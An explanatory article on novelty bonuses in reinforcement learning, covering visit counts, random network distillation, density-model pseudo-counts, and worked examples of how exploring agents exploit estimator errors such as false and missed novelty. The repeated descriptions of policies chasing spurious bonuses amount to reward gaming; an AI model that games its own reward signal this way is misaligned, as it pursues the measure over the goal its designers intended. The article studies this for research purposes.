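# How exploring agents exploit the errors of learned novelty estimators

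## Novelty bonuses and the models that compute them

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A novelty bonus is extra reward, added to the task's own, for reaching observations that are new to the agent. Designers use such bonuses where task rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find one. In a small, simple world, a count of past visits is enough to determine how new a place is. In a video game or a robot's camera feed, almost nothing recurs exactly, so a trained model, the novelty estimator, estimates newness instead. These estimates can be wrong, and the agent trains on them either way. Researchers have derived some of the errors mathematically, measured others and only suspected the rest, and agents do not always exploit them.

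### Policy, return and sparse reward

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Today it is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some moment on. For tasks without a fixed end, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual discounted form, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

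Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with five cells in a column, where the agent can step up or down. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, stepping down has a value of 1 in the cell just above the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the cell above that, so the best policy is to step down everywhere.

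An agent that starts with no knowledge has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn any of this. Suppose it begins in the highest of the three inner cells and steps up or down at random. It then reaches the end with the reward before the end without one in one attempt out of four. With 99 inner cells, it does so in one attempt out of a hundred, and the rest return zero. This is sparse reward, which Murphy defines as a reward of zero for almost all states and actions. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that has become the standard test, is far harder than the column. The player crosses rooms full of traps, and *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes rewards that are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

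The remedy is to replace the task reward e at each step with e + i, where i is the novelty bonus. In the column, an agent that earns more in cells it has rarely entered has a reason to keep going down before it has ever reached the goal. Amin and colleagues class such methods as directed exploration because they use a record of what the agent has already seen, whereas undirected methods rely on chance. Directed methods can do much better. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), an agent trained with a novelty bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most previously published agents had scored close to zero.

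The weight of the bonus relative to the task reward is a separate choice, usually written as a factor β. *Venture* (2026), which applies a novelty reward to robot policies that work from images and language, sets β so that the novelty return of an average episode equals one tenth of the reward for a single success. A policy that gives up successes for novelty then earns less total reward. Over the next four rounds of training, the projected novelty return fell to between 0.04 and 0.05 of the reward for a success, as it should when a bonus shrinks as states become familiar.

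### The exact case: counting visits

If the agent can list every state of its world, the designer can count the visits to each one. Let N(s) be the number of visits to state s, including the current one. The bonus is β/√N(s), so it halves when the number of visits quadruples. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The square root comes from the margin of error of an average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over n samples. The agent estimates an action's reward and consequences by averaging over its experience, so the bonus is roughly proportional to its uncertainty about them. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm that counts how often the agent has taken each action a in each state s, and adds β/√n(s,a) to the estimated value of taking that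 action there. They proved that, with high probability, the agent behaves nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, which grows only polynomially with the size of the world and the precision required.

Some work uses a bonus of 1/N, which falls much faster, with values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01 for the same three visits. Bellemare and colleagues cite a result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can carry a guarantee of this kind, because the agent explores too little. The shape of the bonus therefore matters even when the counts are perfect, and an estimator that distorts the shape can do harm even if it never confuses two places.

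Another advantage of small worlds is that an agent can respond to bonuses it has not yet received. Strehl and Littman's agent recomputes its whole plan as its counts change, so the bonus on an untried action at the far end of the world immediately affects what it does. Neural-network agents do not work like this. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) point out in *#Exploration* that their agent must visit an unseen state before it can receive the bonus for it, so it has to explore randomly at the beginning. Repeated play then spreads the signal slowly. The same limit presumably applies to mistaken bonuses, so a policy will mostly pursue a wrongly high bonus only after it has received one.

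### Why raw counts fail on images

The number of possible grayscale game frames of 96 by 96 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, is about 22,000 digits long. A game produces only a tiny fraction of these, but still too many for exact repeats to be common. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and the cars are in different positions each time it reaches the top of the screen. A count of exact frames would therefore treat every crossing as new. Bellemare and colleagues observe that the visit count of a state in such domains "is almost always zero" before the agent arrives. Every frame then earns the full bonus of 1, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to explore in one direction rather than another. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) still gives this problem as the reason for estimating novelty with a model in large or continuous worlds.

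Counting frames requires a rule for which ones are alike. The simplest method, which Tang and colleagues tried, converts each frame into a short string of bits, called a hash code, and counts the codes. Their basic version multiplies the frame by a random matrix and keeps only the sign of each result, so similar frames tend to share a code. Using more bits distinguishes frames more finely.

Further experiments changed how the frame was prepared before hashing but kept the same learning algorithm and bonus formula. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 0 points with raw pixels, 75 with codes from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress frames and reconstruct them), and 238 with hand-designed features that record the average color in each small square of the screen. On Solaris, another Atari game, the learned codes did better than the hand-designed features, averaging 4,467 points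 against 1,201. The agent averaged 2,758 there with no bonus at all. These are averages over three to five runs, so the smaller gaps deserve little weight. Still, it looks as if no single way of judging similarity between frames suits every game.

Most later estimators leave the grouping to a neural network or another learned model, and three families recur throughout the literature.

- **Density models.** A density model learns from past observations to assign a probability to each new one. From the change in that probability after one more sighting, the estimator derives a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has met this observation or ones like it.
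- **Prediction of a fixed random function.** Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, trains one network, the predictor, to imitate another, the target, whose random weights never change. The bonus is the predictor's error, which tends to be small on observations that resemble its training data.
- **Prediction in learned features.** Here the estimator first learns a compact description of each observation, for instance one that keeps whatever helps to tell which action the agent took, and then predicts the next description from the present one. The bonus is the error of that prediction, so anything the description leaves out earns nothing.

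One related novelty bonus is the distance from an observation to its nearest neighbors in memory. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares this bonus with RND in training a language model.

### False novelty and missed novelty

Generalization error here means the gap between the estimator's score for an observation and the score its true visit history warrants. Suppose the agent has visited a place 100 times, so the count bonus would be 0.1. An estimator that gives 0.5 is scoring the hundredth visit like the fourth. This is false novelty, a high score for something familiar or for something no newer than other observations that score lower. Missed novelty is a low score for an observation unlike anything the agent has encountered.

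The "true visit history" of a frame is hard to define. If no frame recurs, the history depends on which frames count as the same place, and the estimator exists because nobody had a ready way to decide that. In practice, researchers judge an estimator against a quantity they can read from the simulator, such as the player's room or position on a map. An estimator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

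An agent circling a parked car in a simulated city encounters false novelty, because each step changes thousands of pixels in its view without taking it anywhere new. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) warns that an agent in a 3D world may linger in such a "visually novel, yet narrow subset of states". Tam, Roy and colleagues placed agents in a city 270 meters square with no task reward, only a bonus for observations far from those already in the episode's memory, and counted how many squares of a map each agent reached. They kept the exploration method the same and varied the features it compared. An image encoder pretrained on captioned photographs doubled the coverage relative to visual features learned during the agent's own training. Features taken from written descriptions of the scene increased it up to threefold.

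Coverage is indirect evidence, because it shows where the agents went but not the novelty bonus they received for each view. A control experiment in a simulated house makes the interpretation more plausible. Tam and colleagues reassigned the captions so that they grouped scenes by superficial visual resemblance, while keeping each caption about as frequent as before. The resulting agent learned to lift objects faster than one with ordinary RND, but it failed at the harder tasks of placing and finding objects. Coarser grouping therefore helped a little by itself, though most of the benefit depended on which scenes were grouped together.

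False novelty can also arise after the model has computed the novelty score. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when designers rescale novelty by the statistics of the current batch of episodes, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain as episodes become more alike. The score also no longer keeps the same scale from one policy update to the next.

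An estimator can miss novelty when little changes on the screen. When a player picks up a key, a few dozen pixels change and a locked door can now be opened, but an estimator that has seen the room many times may well score the frame as old. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) report in *Self-supervised network distillation* that RND picks up only large changes and that small ones are "almost invisible to it", which they attribute to the features the random target supplies. When they also trained the target, to push the features of similar frames apart, the average reward in Montezuma's Revenge rose from 5.33 to between 7.76 and 8.87, depending on the variant. In another game, Gravitar, two of their three variants did worse than plain RND.

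The same estimator can both underestimate and overestimate novelty. Tang and colleagues get their learned codes by rounding the output of each unit in a network to 0 or 1. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.7 both round to 1, so two dissimilar frames can get the same code, and the newer frame then starts with the older one's count. If a unit's output is close to 0.5, its rounded value can flip during training, and a frame that the agent has seen a hundred times may then get a new code and a count of 1. Tang and colleagues added noise during training to reduce the collisions and a penalty term to reduce the flips.

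The two errors harm an agent differently but can lead to the same behavior. Suppose an agent is choosing between two rooms, neither of which has any task reward. It has entered the left room 100 times, so the correct bonus there is 0.1, and the right room 4 times, so the correct bonus there is 0.5. If the estimator gives 0.6 for the left room, false novelty attracts the agent to the wrong room. Now suppose the estimator correctly gives 0.1 for the left room, but the agent has never entered the right room, so the correct bonus for its first visit is 1. If the estimator gives 0.05 for that visit, the agent has no reason to go back, and whatever lies beyond the room stays unexplored. In both cases the agent ends up going left, and the true counts are needed to tell which error caused it.

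The errors also differ in how easily they are corrected. An agent keeps visiting a room wrongly scored as novel, and the score falls if the estimator can learn from the data collected there. Exploration doesn't correct missed novelty, because the agent mostly avoids rooms with low scores and its occasional visits lower those scores further.

### Errors of the model and noise in the world

Both errors come from how a model fits the observations it has and extrapolates to others, and they can occur in a world with no randomness. They therefore differ from the better-known "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next can become fixated on a screen of random static, because static stays unpredictable however good the model becomes. Burda and colleagues list such randomness separately from prediction error due to scarce data, an inadequate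 model or imperfect training. RND avoids the problem by training its model to predict the output of a fixed, deterministic function of the current frame.

Some cases are hard to classify. Pecháč and colleagues report that every agent they trained on the Atari game Pitfall scored zero. They suspect that the agents mistook noise for novelty, because the game's creatures blink or wander at random through rooms that look much alike. Although the creatures move at random, each frame still has one correct target output, so a predictor that fitted the frames better could learn not to treat a creature in a new spot as novel.

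## Curiosity as a game between policy and estimator

The predictor in RND learns to reduce its error, while the policy receives that error as a bonus and learns to go where it is large. The same is true of any bonus that equals a prediction error. Because the policy and the estimator push the error in opposite directions, exploration is a game between them in the mathematical sense. Exact solutions to simple versions of this game show which mistaken bonuses should fade with training and which can last forever.

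### Curiosity, boredom and adversarial networks

The idea dates from 1990 and appeared in print in Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The design has two neural networks, a world model and a controller, which is an older name for a policy. The controller chooses the agent's actions, and the world model predicts what the agent will observe after each one. The controller receives the model's prediction error as its reward. Because the model trains on the observed results, repeating an action makes its results more predictable and less rewarding, and the controller moves on to something else, which is the "boredom" of the title. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which the model's loss is the controller's gain.

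In the first implementation, an extra output of the model learned to predict how large the model's error would be, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised this output. The controller was maximizing a prediction of the error, which could also be wrong.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that rewarding prediction error has the flaw now known as the noisy TV problem. He proposed rewarding the agent for improvement instead, measured as the change in the model's reliability after a training step, so that a high error that never falls earns nothing. In a test world of 100 states with some random and some fixed reactions, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea to the agent's whole stored history, rewarding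 the agent for every bit that the model learns to save in encoding it. A dark room and a screen of white noise then both give no reward, since further training saves no bits in either.

Looking back on the 1990 design in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) writes that the controller may settle where the world model M keeps failing "due to randomness, or due to computational limitations of M". Computational limitations can keep the error high even where nothing is random.

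The same paper connects curiosity to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Schmidhuber turns the curiosity game into a GAN by cutting each episode to a single step. The controller receives no input and outputs an image. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given set of real images and 0 if it does not, and the model has to predict this result. In a fixed share of episodes, a real image replaces the controller's, so that the model is trained on both kinds. A controller that maximizes the model's error learns to produce increasingly realistic images. The paper is partly an argument about who had the idea first, but the mapping is useful regardless of that dispute. GANs are the standard example of one network learning to exploit another's mistakes, so it is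 natural to expect a policy to exploit a novelty estimator's mistakes in the same way.

### When the estimator can fit everything

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, write RND and several related bonuses in one form:

max over π, min over ψ, of E[ ‖f(o; ψ) − g(o)‖² ]

Here π is the policy and f is the estimator's network, with weights ψ. The correct output for an observation o is g(o), which in RND comes from the fixed random target. E is the average over the observations that the policy visits. For any given policy, the inner minimization finds the estimator weights with the smallest average error on those observations. The outer maximization then finds the policy that makes this smallest error as large as possible.

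If some setting of the weights gives the correct output for every observation, the inner minimum is zero whatever the policy does, so all policies tie. Lee and colleagues conclude that in deterministic worlds such as Atari games, the bonus has no effect on the policy once the model has converged. Designers generally want this. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the bonus to fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics.

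In this case, the policy receives bonuses only until the estimator has finished learning. Suppose the bonus for a room starts at 1 and each visit removes a tenth of what is left. The total bonus from that room can never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If a second room is more intricate and each visit removes only a hundredth, its total can reach 100. After 22 visits to each, the bonus is 0.10 in the first room and 0.80 in the second, although a count-based bonus would be about 0.21 in both. False novelty draws the policy to the second room because the predictor learns that room more slowly. More visits remove the error, but this takes time.

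A fading bonus can still determine everything the agent does throughout training. With the count bonus 1/√N, the first N visits to a state earn about 2√N in total, which grows without limit, while the average per visit falls to zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies an agent that can either make an informative inspection or keep running a display whose changing labels give no evidence about the world. Under a pseudo-count bonus, every policy has an infinite total and a long-run average of zero, so neither figure can be used to distinguish good exploration from bad. Over any finite horizon of 64 steps or more, however, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection, because running the display spreads the agent's visits over more labels. The predictor in this example keeps an exact count, so the failure comes from what the bonus rewards, not from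 generalization error.

The policy's other source of novelty reward is the estimator's forgetting. In the inner minimum, the estimator fits everything the policy visits at once. A network that trains mostly on recent observations may lose its fit to older ones, and the policy is then rewarded again for visiting places the network had already learned. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this cycle in a gridworld small enough to compute every model exactly. They alternately fitted a density model to the latest policy and trained the policy against the latest density model. The policy and model kept shifting between the left and right halves of the world in response to each other, without settling.

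Lee and colleagues addressed the cycling with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the other's past behavior. In practice, they fitted the density model to all the data collected since the start. On a simulated robot arm that had to find unknown goals, the agent with averaging explored faster, while the agent without it did about as well as the best competing bonus, so the averaging seems to have mattered more than the choice of estimator. An agent that cycles between two halves of a world never has a good exploration policy at any one moment, but it still gathers data from both halves. They suggest that this is why prediction-error bonuses succeed on hard games despite the cycling.

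### A predictor with too little capacity

The smallest estimator that cannot fit its world is a single number. Take two rooms, where the correct output is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and let the predictor output the same number w in both. If the policy spends a fraction p of its time in the first room, the average squared error is

p(w − 1)² + (1 − p)(w + 1)² = 1 − 2(2p − 1)w + w².

The predictor's error is lowest at w = 2p − 1, where it equals 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

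| Time in first room (p) | Best w | Bonus in first room | Bonus in second room | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The average reward is greatest at p = 1/2. Whenever the agent favors one room, the reward in the other becomes larger, so the agent returns to it. At an even split, every visit to either room earns a reward of 1, and this never declines. A count-based bonus would have fallen to 0.01 after 10,000 visits to each room. The agent keeps alternating between two rooms it already knows, even though the predictor has converged and the world contains no randomness.

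With only two rooms, this does no harm. A designer might want an even split, and some bonuses are intended to reward it permanently. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) analyze a game in which a forecaster assigns probabilities to the situations the agent could be in, and the agent earns log(1/q) for reaching one with probability q. The agent's reward is the forecaster's loss, and even the best forecaster cannot bring it to zero, because the agent can vary where it goes. The value of the game is the highest entropy the agent can achieve, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its visits. For two rooms that is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

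This bonus fails when there is a third room that the agent has never visited and whose correct output is 0. Alternating between the first two rooms has left the predictor at w = 0, which happens to be right for the third, so the first visit yields a bonus of zero. Staying would not help, since every step there lowers the average bonus. The policy that maximizes this bonus therefore never enters the third room, while the two familiar rooms continue to yield a bonus of 1. Under the forecaster's bonus, by contrast, access to a third room would raise the best attainable average from 0.69 to ln 3 (about 1.10), and the agent would spend a third of its time there.

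Training the predictor faster makes this worse. Suppose that after each visit w moves a fraction α of the way toward the correct output for that room. An agent that switches rooms at every step then receives a bonus of 4/(2 − α)² per visit, which is 1.01 for α = 0.01 and 1.11 for α = 0.1. At α = 1 the predictor is correct only for the last room visited, so the agent receives 4 every time. Faster learning made mistaken bonuses disappear sooner in the earlier case, where the estimator could fit everything. Here the estimator lacks the capacity to fit every room, and faster learning also makes it forget more of what it learned in the previous room.

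Rewarding improvement, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, shrinks the permanent bonus without removing it. Each visit improves the prediction for the current room, and the next visit, to the other room, undoes the improvement. If the reward is the drop in squared error after one training step, the alternating agent still earns 0.21 per visit forever for α = 0.1, and 0.02 for α = 0.01. The general reason, given in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), is that both of the 1991 rewards depend only on the transition the agent has just made, so neither deducts anything when the model gets worse elsewhere.

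Bhaskara and Wang's reward starts from the change in the model's error, summed over every transition visited so far. In the two-room world that sum is zero once the alternation has settled, because the error rises in one room by as much as it falls in the other. Schmidhuber's 2008 version, which counts bits saved over the whole history, should give the same result. Recomputing the error on the entire history at each step takes too much computation, so Bhaskara and Wang derive a substitute: the current error minus the error that will remain when training is complete, which a second network learns to predict. They note that for a model of limited size this remainder includes whatever the model lacks the capacity to learn, so subtracting it steers the agent toward what the model can still improve on. Their agent learned a more accurate world model than agents rewarded with raw prediction error,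 visit counts or RND, and learned it faster. The test, however, was a gridworld that mixed learnable transitions with random ones, so it is good evidence about noise but little evidence about models that are too small.

Unlike a single number, a network with millions of weights can fit both rooms. The argument still applies to the network if some observations compete for the same weights, so that fitting one worsens the fit to another, and the agent can move between them.

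### The highest of many noisy scores

Errors can mislead a policy even if they are random and average zero. Suppose 1,000 familiar frames each have a correct score of 0.1, and the estimator adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. The average score is still about 0.1, but the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.24 = 0.75. About six of the familiar frames can be expected to score higher than a new frame that the estimator correctly scores at 0.6.

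The effect grows with the number of frames to choose from. The highest score is about 0.41 among ten familiar frames, 0.60 among a hundred and 1.07 among a million. An estimator that looks accurate on a random sample of frames can therefore be badly wrong about the frames a policy would seek out. A larger world makes this problem worse, even if the typical error stays the same.

The agent's behavior from here depends on whether the estimator keeps learning. Suppose it does, and one visit is enough to correct a frame's score. The agent goes to the highest-scoring frame, the score there drops to 0.1, and the agent moves to the next one. After about six wasted visits, the new frame has the highest score. If each correction takes ten visits, the agent wastes about sixty. In both cases, the selection effect delays the agent's arrival at the new frame. A real network may prolong the delay, because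 each correction also changes the scores of other frames and can raise some of them.

If the designer freezes the estimator, the minimum over ψ drops out of the formula and there is no longer a game. The policy maximizes a fixed score, so it can return to the familiar frame at 0.75 indefinitely without lowering that score, and longer training only makes it better at getting there. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists updating the model from current interaction as one of four defining features of computational curiosity. A frozen novelty score lacks this feature, but designers do use such scores, for instance to penalize novelty.

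One advantage of freezing the estimator is that it cannot forget, so an agent gains nothing merely by alternating between rooms. The designer can also search for overrated frames before training begins, because the scores will not change afterward. But any frames the designer misses will stay overrated.

### How far the comparison with adversarial networks holds

A GAN's generator sets every pixel of its output, but a policy only chooses actions, and the environment determines what the agent observes. Tiapkin and colleagues formalize this limit by letting their forecaster choose any distribution of visits while restricting the agent to distributions that the environment's dynamics allow. In those distributions, the probability of visiting a state at a given step equals the total probability of moving there from the step before. The agent therefore can't reach most of the strange synthetic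 inputs that would produce an estimator's largest errors.

The limit also changes the selection effect, because an agent that cannot stand still collects the scores along a whole route. Among 1,000 routes of 100 familiar frames each, with no frames in common, the errors largely cancel within each route, so the best route averages only about 0.165 per frame. A route through a wholly new area averages 0.6, well above that, but a route with 99 familiar frames and one new one averages 0.105, which is below the best familiar route. Random errors are therefore more likely to hide a small novelty on a familiar route, such as a key the player has just picked up, than a whole new area.

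In a real network, however, errors are correlated because similar frames tend to get similar scores. This correlation makes extreme errors rarer but easier to exploit. If the 1,000 frames fall into 50 groups that each share one error, the best group scores about 0.55, which is less than 0.75 and just under the new frame's score, but the agent can move around within that group without losing the bonus.

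The policy also has less information than a generator does. In the first version of the 1990 system, as in a GAN, training passed error signals backward through the model into the controller, and so could compute which change to the controller's output would raise the model's error. An agent that receives the bonus only as a reward lacks this information and must first come across an overrated observation by other means. The policy is not trying to deceive the estimator and need not even represent it, since training makes actions more likely if high reward followed them. Part of the reward usually comes from the task, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

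None of the calculations above assumes that the agent intends to exploit the estimator. The alternating agent earns its bonus of 1 whether it found the pattern by search or by accident. The two-room result also holds when the agent's reach is limited, provided it can walk from one room to the other. The selection effect is strongest for frozen estimators and remains as a delay for those that keep learning.

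The comparison is weakest as a reason to expect that a policy will find the estimator's worst mistakes. The formula takes a maximum over all policies, whereas training adjusts one policy in small steps. Schmidhuber notes that even for GANs, the convergence proofs for gradient training guarantee only a locally stable outcome, which may not be the best one. The solutions therefore give an upper limit on what a policy could gain from a faulty estimator, and actual policies may gain much less. *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, by Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, reports that RND neither measures novelty accurately nor optimizes it well.

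## Visit counts estimated by density models and by coin flips

In the two-room game, a bonus equal to the prediction error never faded, whereas a count-based bonus would have faded at a known rate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate visit counts with a trained model. One method trains a density model and measures how much a frame's probability changes after one more training step. Another trains a network to predict random coin flips. Both methods depend on how a model generalizes, so they can give a high count to a frame the agent has never seen.

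### From a change in probability to a count

Suppose an agent has seen n frames, N of them identical to the current one. A model that keeps exact tallies gives this frame a probability of N/n, and one more sighting raises it to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues apply the same two equations to any density model. Let ρ be the model's probability for the frame before one more training step on it, and ρ′ its probability afterward:

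ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

N and n are now unknowns, the pseudo-count and a pseudo-total. The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second and solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If a frame has probability ρ = 0.01 and the training step doubles it to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.01 × 0.98/0.01 = 0.98, or about one earlier visit. If the step raises the probability only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 0.01 × 0.9899/0.0001, or about 99. The bonus 1/√N is about 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

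The formula doesn't use the actual number of visits. If the agent has never seen a frame but training on it barely changes the model, the frame still gets a count of 99, which is missed novelty. If the agent has seen a frame 99 times but the model has since forgotten it, the probability may double again, reducing the count to 1, which is false novelty.

There are so many possible screens that ρ and ρ′ are both tiny, and 1 − ρ′ is practically 1. The pseudo-count then depends only on the ratio ρ′/ρ. The logarithm of this ratio, log ρ′ − log ρ, is the prediction gain, and the pseudo-count is approximately 1/(e^gain − 1). *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses this form. Prediction gain resembles Schmidhuber's 2008 reward for bits saved, but it measures improvement only on the current frame, so it is not reduced when the same training step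 makes the model worse on other frames.

### When training lowers the probability

Bellemare and colleagues call a density model learning-positive if training on a frame never lowers the model's probability for that frame (ρ′ ≥ ρ). If ρ′ equals ρ, the denominator is zero, the count is infinite and the bonus is zero. If ρ′ is lower than ρ, the count is negative. For example, with ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 0.009 the count is −9.9, which has no real square root, so the bonus is undefined.

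Simple models built from tallies meet this condition, but a neural network may not. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that would raise the frame's probability if the step were small enough, but a larger step can overshoot and lower it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) sets every negative prediction gain to zero, which makes the bonus zero too. If the overshoot happens on a new frame, the agent gets as little bonus as it would for a frame it has seen a million times. The error may last for only one visit, but without a bonus from that visit, the agent has no reason to return.

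### An accurate model with the wrong counts

The pseudo-count also depends on how fast the model learns. After each frame, a simple density model might move its probability for that frame a fraction α of the way toward 1, and its probabilities for all other frames the same fraction of the way toward 0. The formula then reduces to N = ρ(1 − α)/α. For example, a frame that makes up 1% of the million frames seen so far has a true count of 10,000.

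| Step size α | Pseudo-count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n + 1) | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| n^(−2/3), now 0.0001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 throughout | 10 | 0.32 |

All three models correctly give the frame a probability of about 0.01, but only the first gives the correct count. With a constant step size, the count stays at 10 however long the agent plays. Bellemare and colleagues use the middle case as an example. They prove that pseudo-counts eventually grow in proportion to real counts if the model's probabilities settle in proportion to the true frequencies and its changes shrink like 1/n. Even then, the ratio of pseudo-count to real count can differ from frame to frame.

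A neural network is hard to train on such a schedule. Ostrovski and colleagues tested several schedules on a million frames of random play. A constant learning rate of 0.001 gave one of the two lowest errors and was the more robust of the two. They kept that rate and instead multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of training steps so far.

This makes bonuses fade partly with training time instead of with visits. Suppose the first frame of a new room has a prediction gain of 10. After 10,000 training steps, the scaled gain is 0.01, the pseudo-count about 100 and the bonus 0.1. After a million steps, the same prediction gain gives a pseudo-count of about 1,000 and a bonus of 0.03. The room can still stand out from other frames, because the same factor reduces their gains too. But its bonus is now smaller relative to the task rewards, which have not shrunk.

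### Results on Atari games

The 2016 density model was CTS (context tree switching). It works on frames reduced to 42 by 42 pixels and eight shades of gray. A separate predictor for each pixel uses up to four adjacent pixels, and the model multiplies the 1,764 resulting probabilities.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the density model's estimated visit counts, called pseudo-counts, on the game Freeway. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking the chicken up the screen for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at first and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, which were 1,285 for the top of the screen and about 140,000 for the starting position. The ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two positions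 was also wrong. The pseudo-count for the top rose slightly during a waiting period, because frames of the chicken at the top and at the start look similar.

These rough counts were good enough to change the agent's behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached 15 rooms with the bonus but only two without it. With the bonus, its average score rose to 3,439 after 100 million frames.

Results with a different learning algorithm, A3C, were more mixed. With the bonus, the agent failed to score at least 50% more than random play in 10 of 60 games, down from 15 without it. But the score after 200 million frames fell from 34,363 to 8,706 in Up and Down, and from 32,613 to 15,077 in H.E.R.O. The scores are not enough to determine whether false novelty drew the agent away from the task in these games, or whether a bonus based on exact counts would have distracted it too.

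Ostrovski and colleagues replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that also predicts each pixel from earlier ones but applies the same weights at every position. They used a small version because the agent has to evaluate the model twice and train it once at every step. The table shows their results on the seven Atari games with the sparsest rewards. The scores with a bonus are the highest within 150 million frames, averaged over three runs, and the scores without a bonus come from earlier work.

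| Game | No bonus | CTS bonus | PixelCNN bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

The PixelCNN agent had a higher maximum score than the CTS agent in 52 of 57 games. Montezuma's Revenge was one of the exceptions. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quality of the model. PixelCNN's prediction gains varied less from one frame to the next and had clearer peaks at rare events. To test whether shared weights alone explained this, they built a version of CTS that, like PixelCNN, used the same predictor at every position. In two games with frequent rewards, this version did about as little harm as PixelCNN, but in Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture, it was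 no better than the original CTS.

The learning algorithm mattered as much as the density model. Both agents learned partly from the total reward that followed each action, so a bonus received once could immediately raise the value of actions taken long before it. In the hardest games, neither this kind of update nor the PixelCNN bonus helped much alone, but together they led to rapid progress. An agent can therefore fail to respond to a bonus, correct or mistaken, because the bonus fades before the agent learns to reach it.

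In Montezuma's Revenge, one mistaken bonus lasted long enough for the agent to learn to seek it. PixelCNN's constant learning rate keeps it adapting to the latest frames, so a change of room always produced some prediction gain, and therefore a bonus. The agent routinely went back to the right-hand side of a room with torches, although it had been there many times and earned no task reward for returning. Ostrovski and colleagues nevertheless regard this false novelty as a benefit, because such bonuses serve as milestones that the agent learns to return to.

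They also tried multiplying the prediction gain by 10 or 100. Some runs reached record scores, including 6,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, but performance could become less stable later. They capped the reward at 1 per step, so a bonus that is too large everywhere becomes practically constant and gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

### When frames share a count

A density model has to generalize, or every frame would count as new. But generalization can also give an unseen frame a high count because its parts are familiar. Suppose a model treats the left and right halves of the screen as independent, and a particular left half and a particular right half have each appeared in 100 of 1,000 frames. For the frame that combines them, ρ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. One more training step on that frame gives ρ′ = (101/1,001)², or about 0.01018, so the pseudo-count is about 55. It would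 be the same whether the two halves had always appeared together, making the true count 100, or never had, making it zero.

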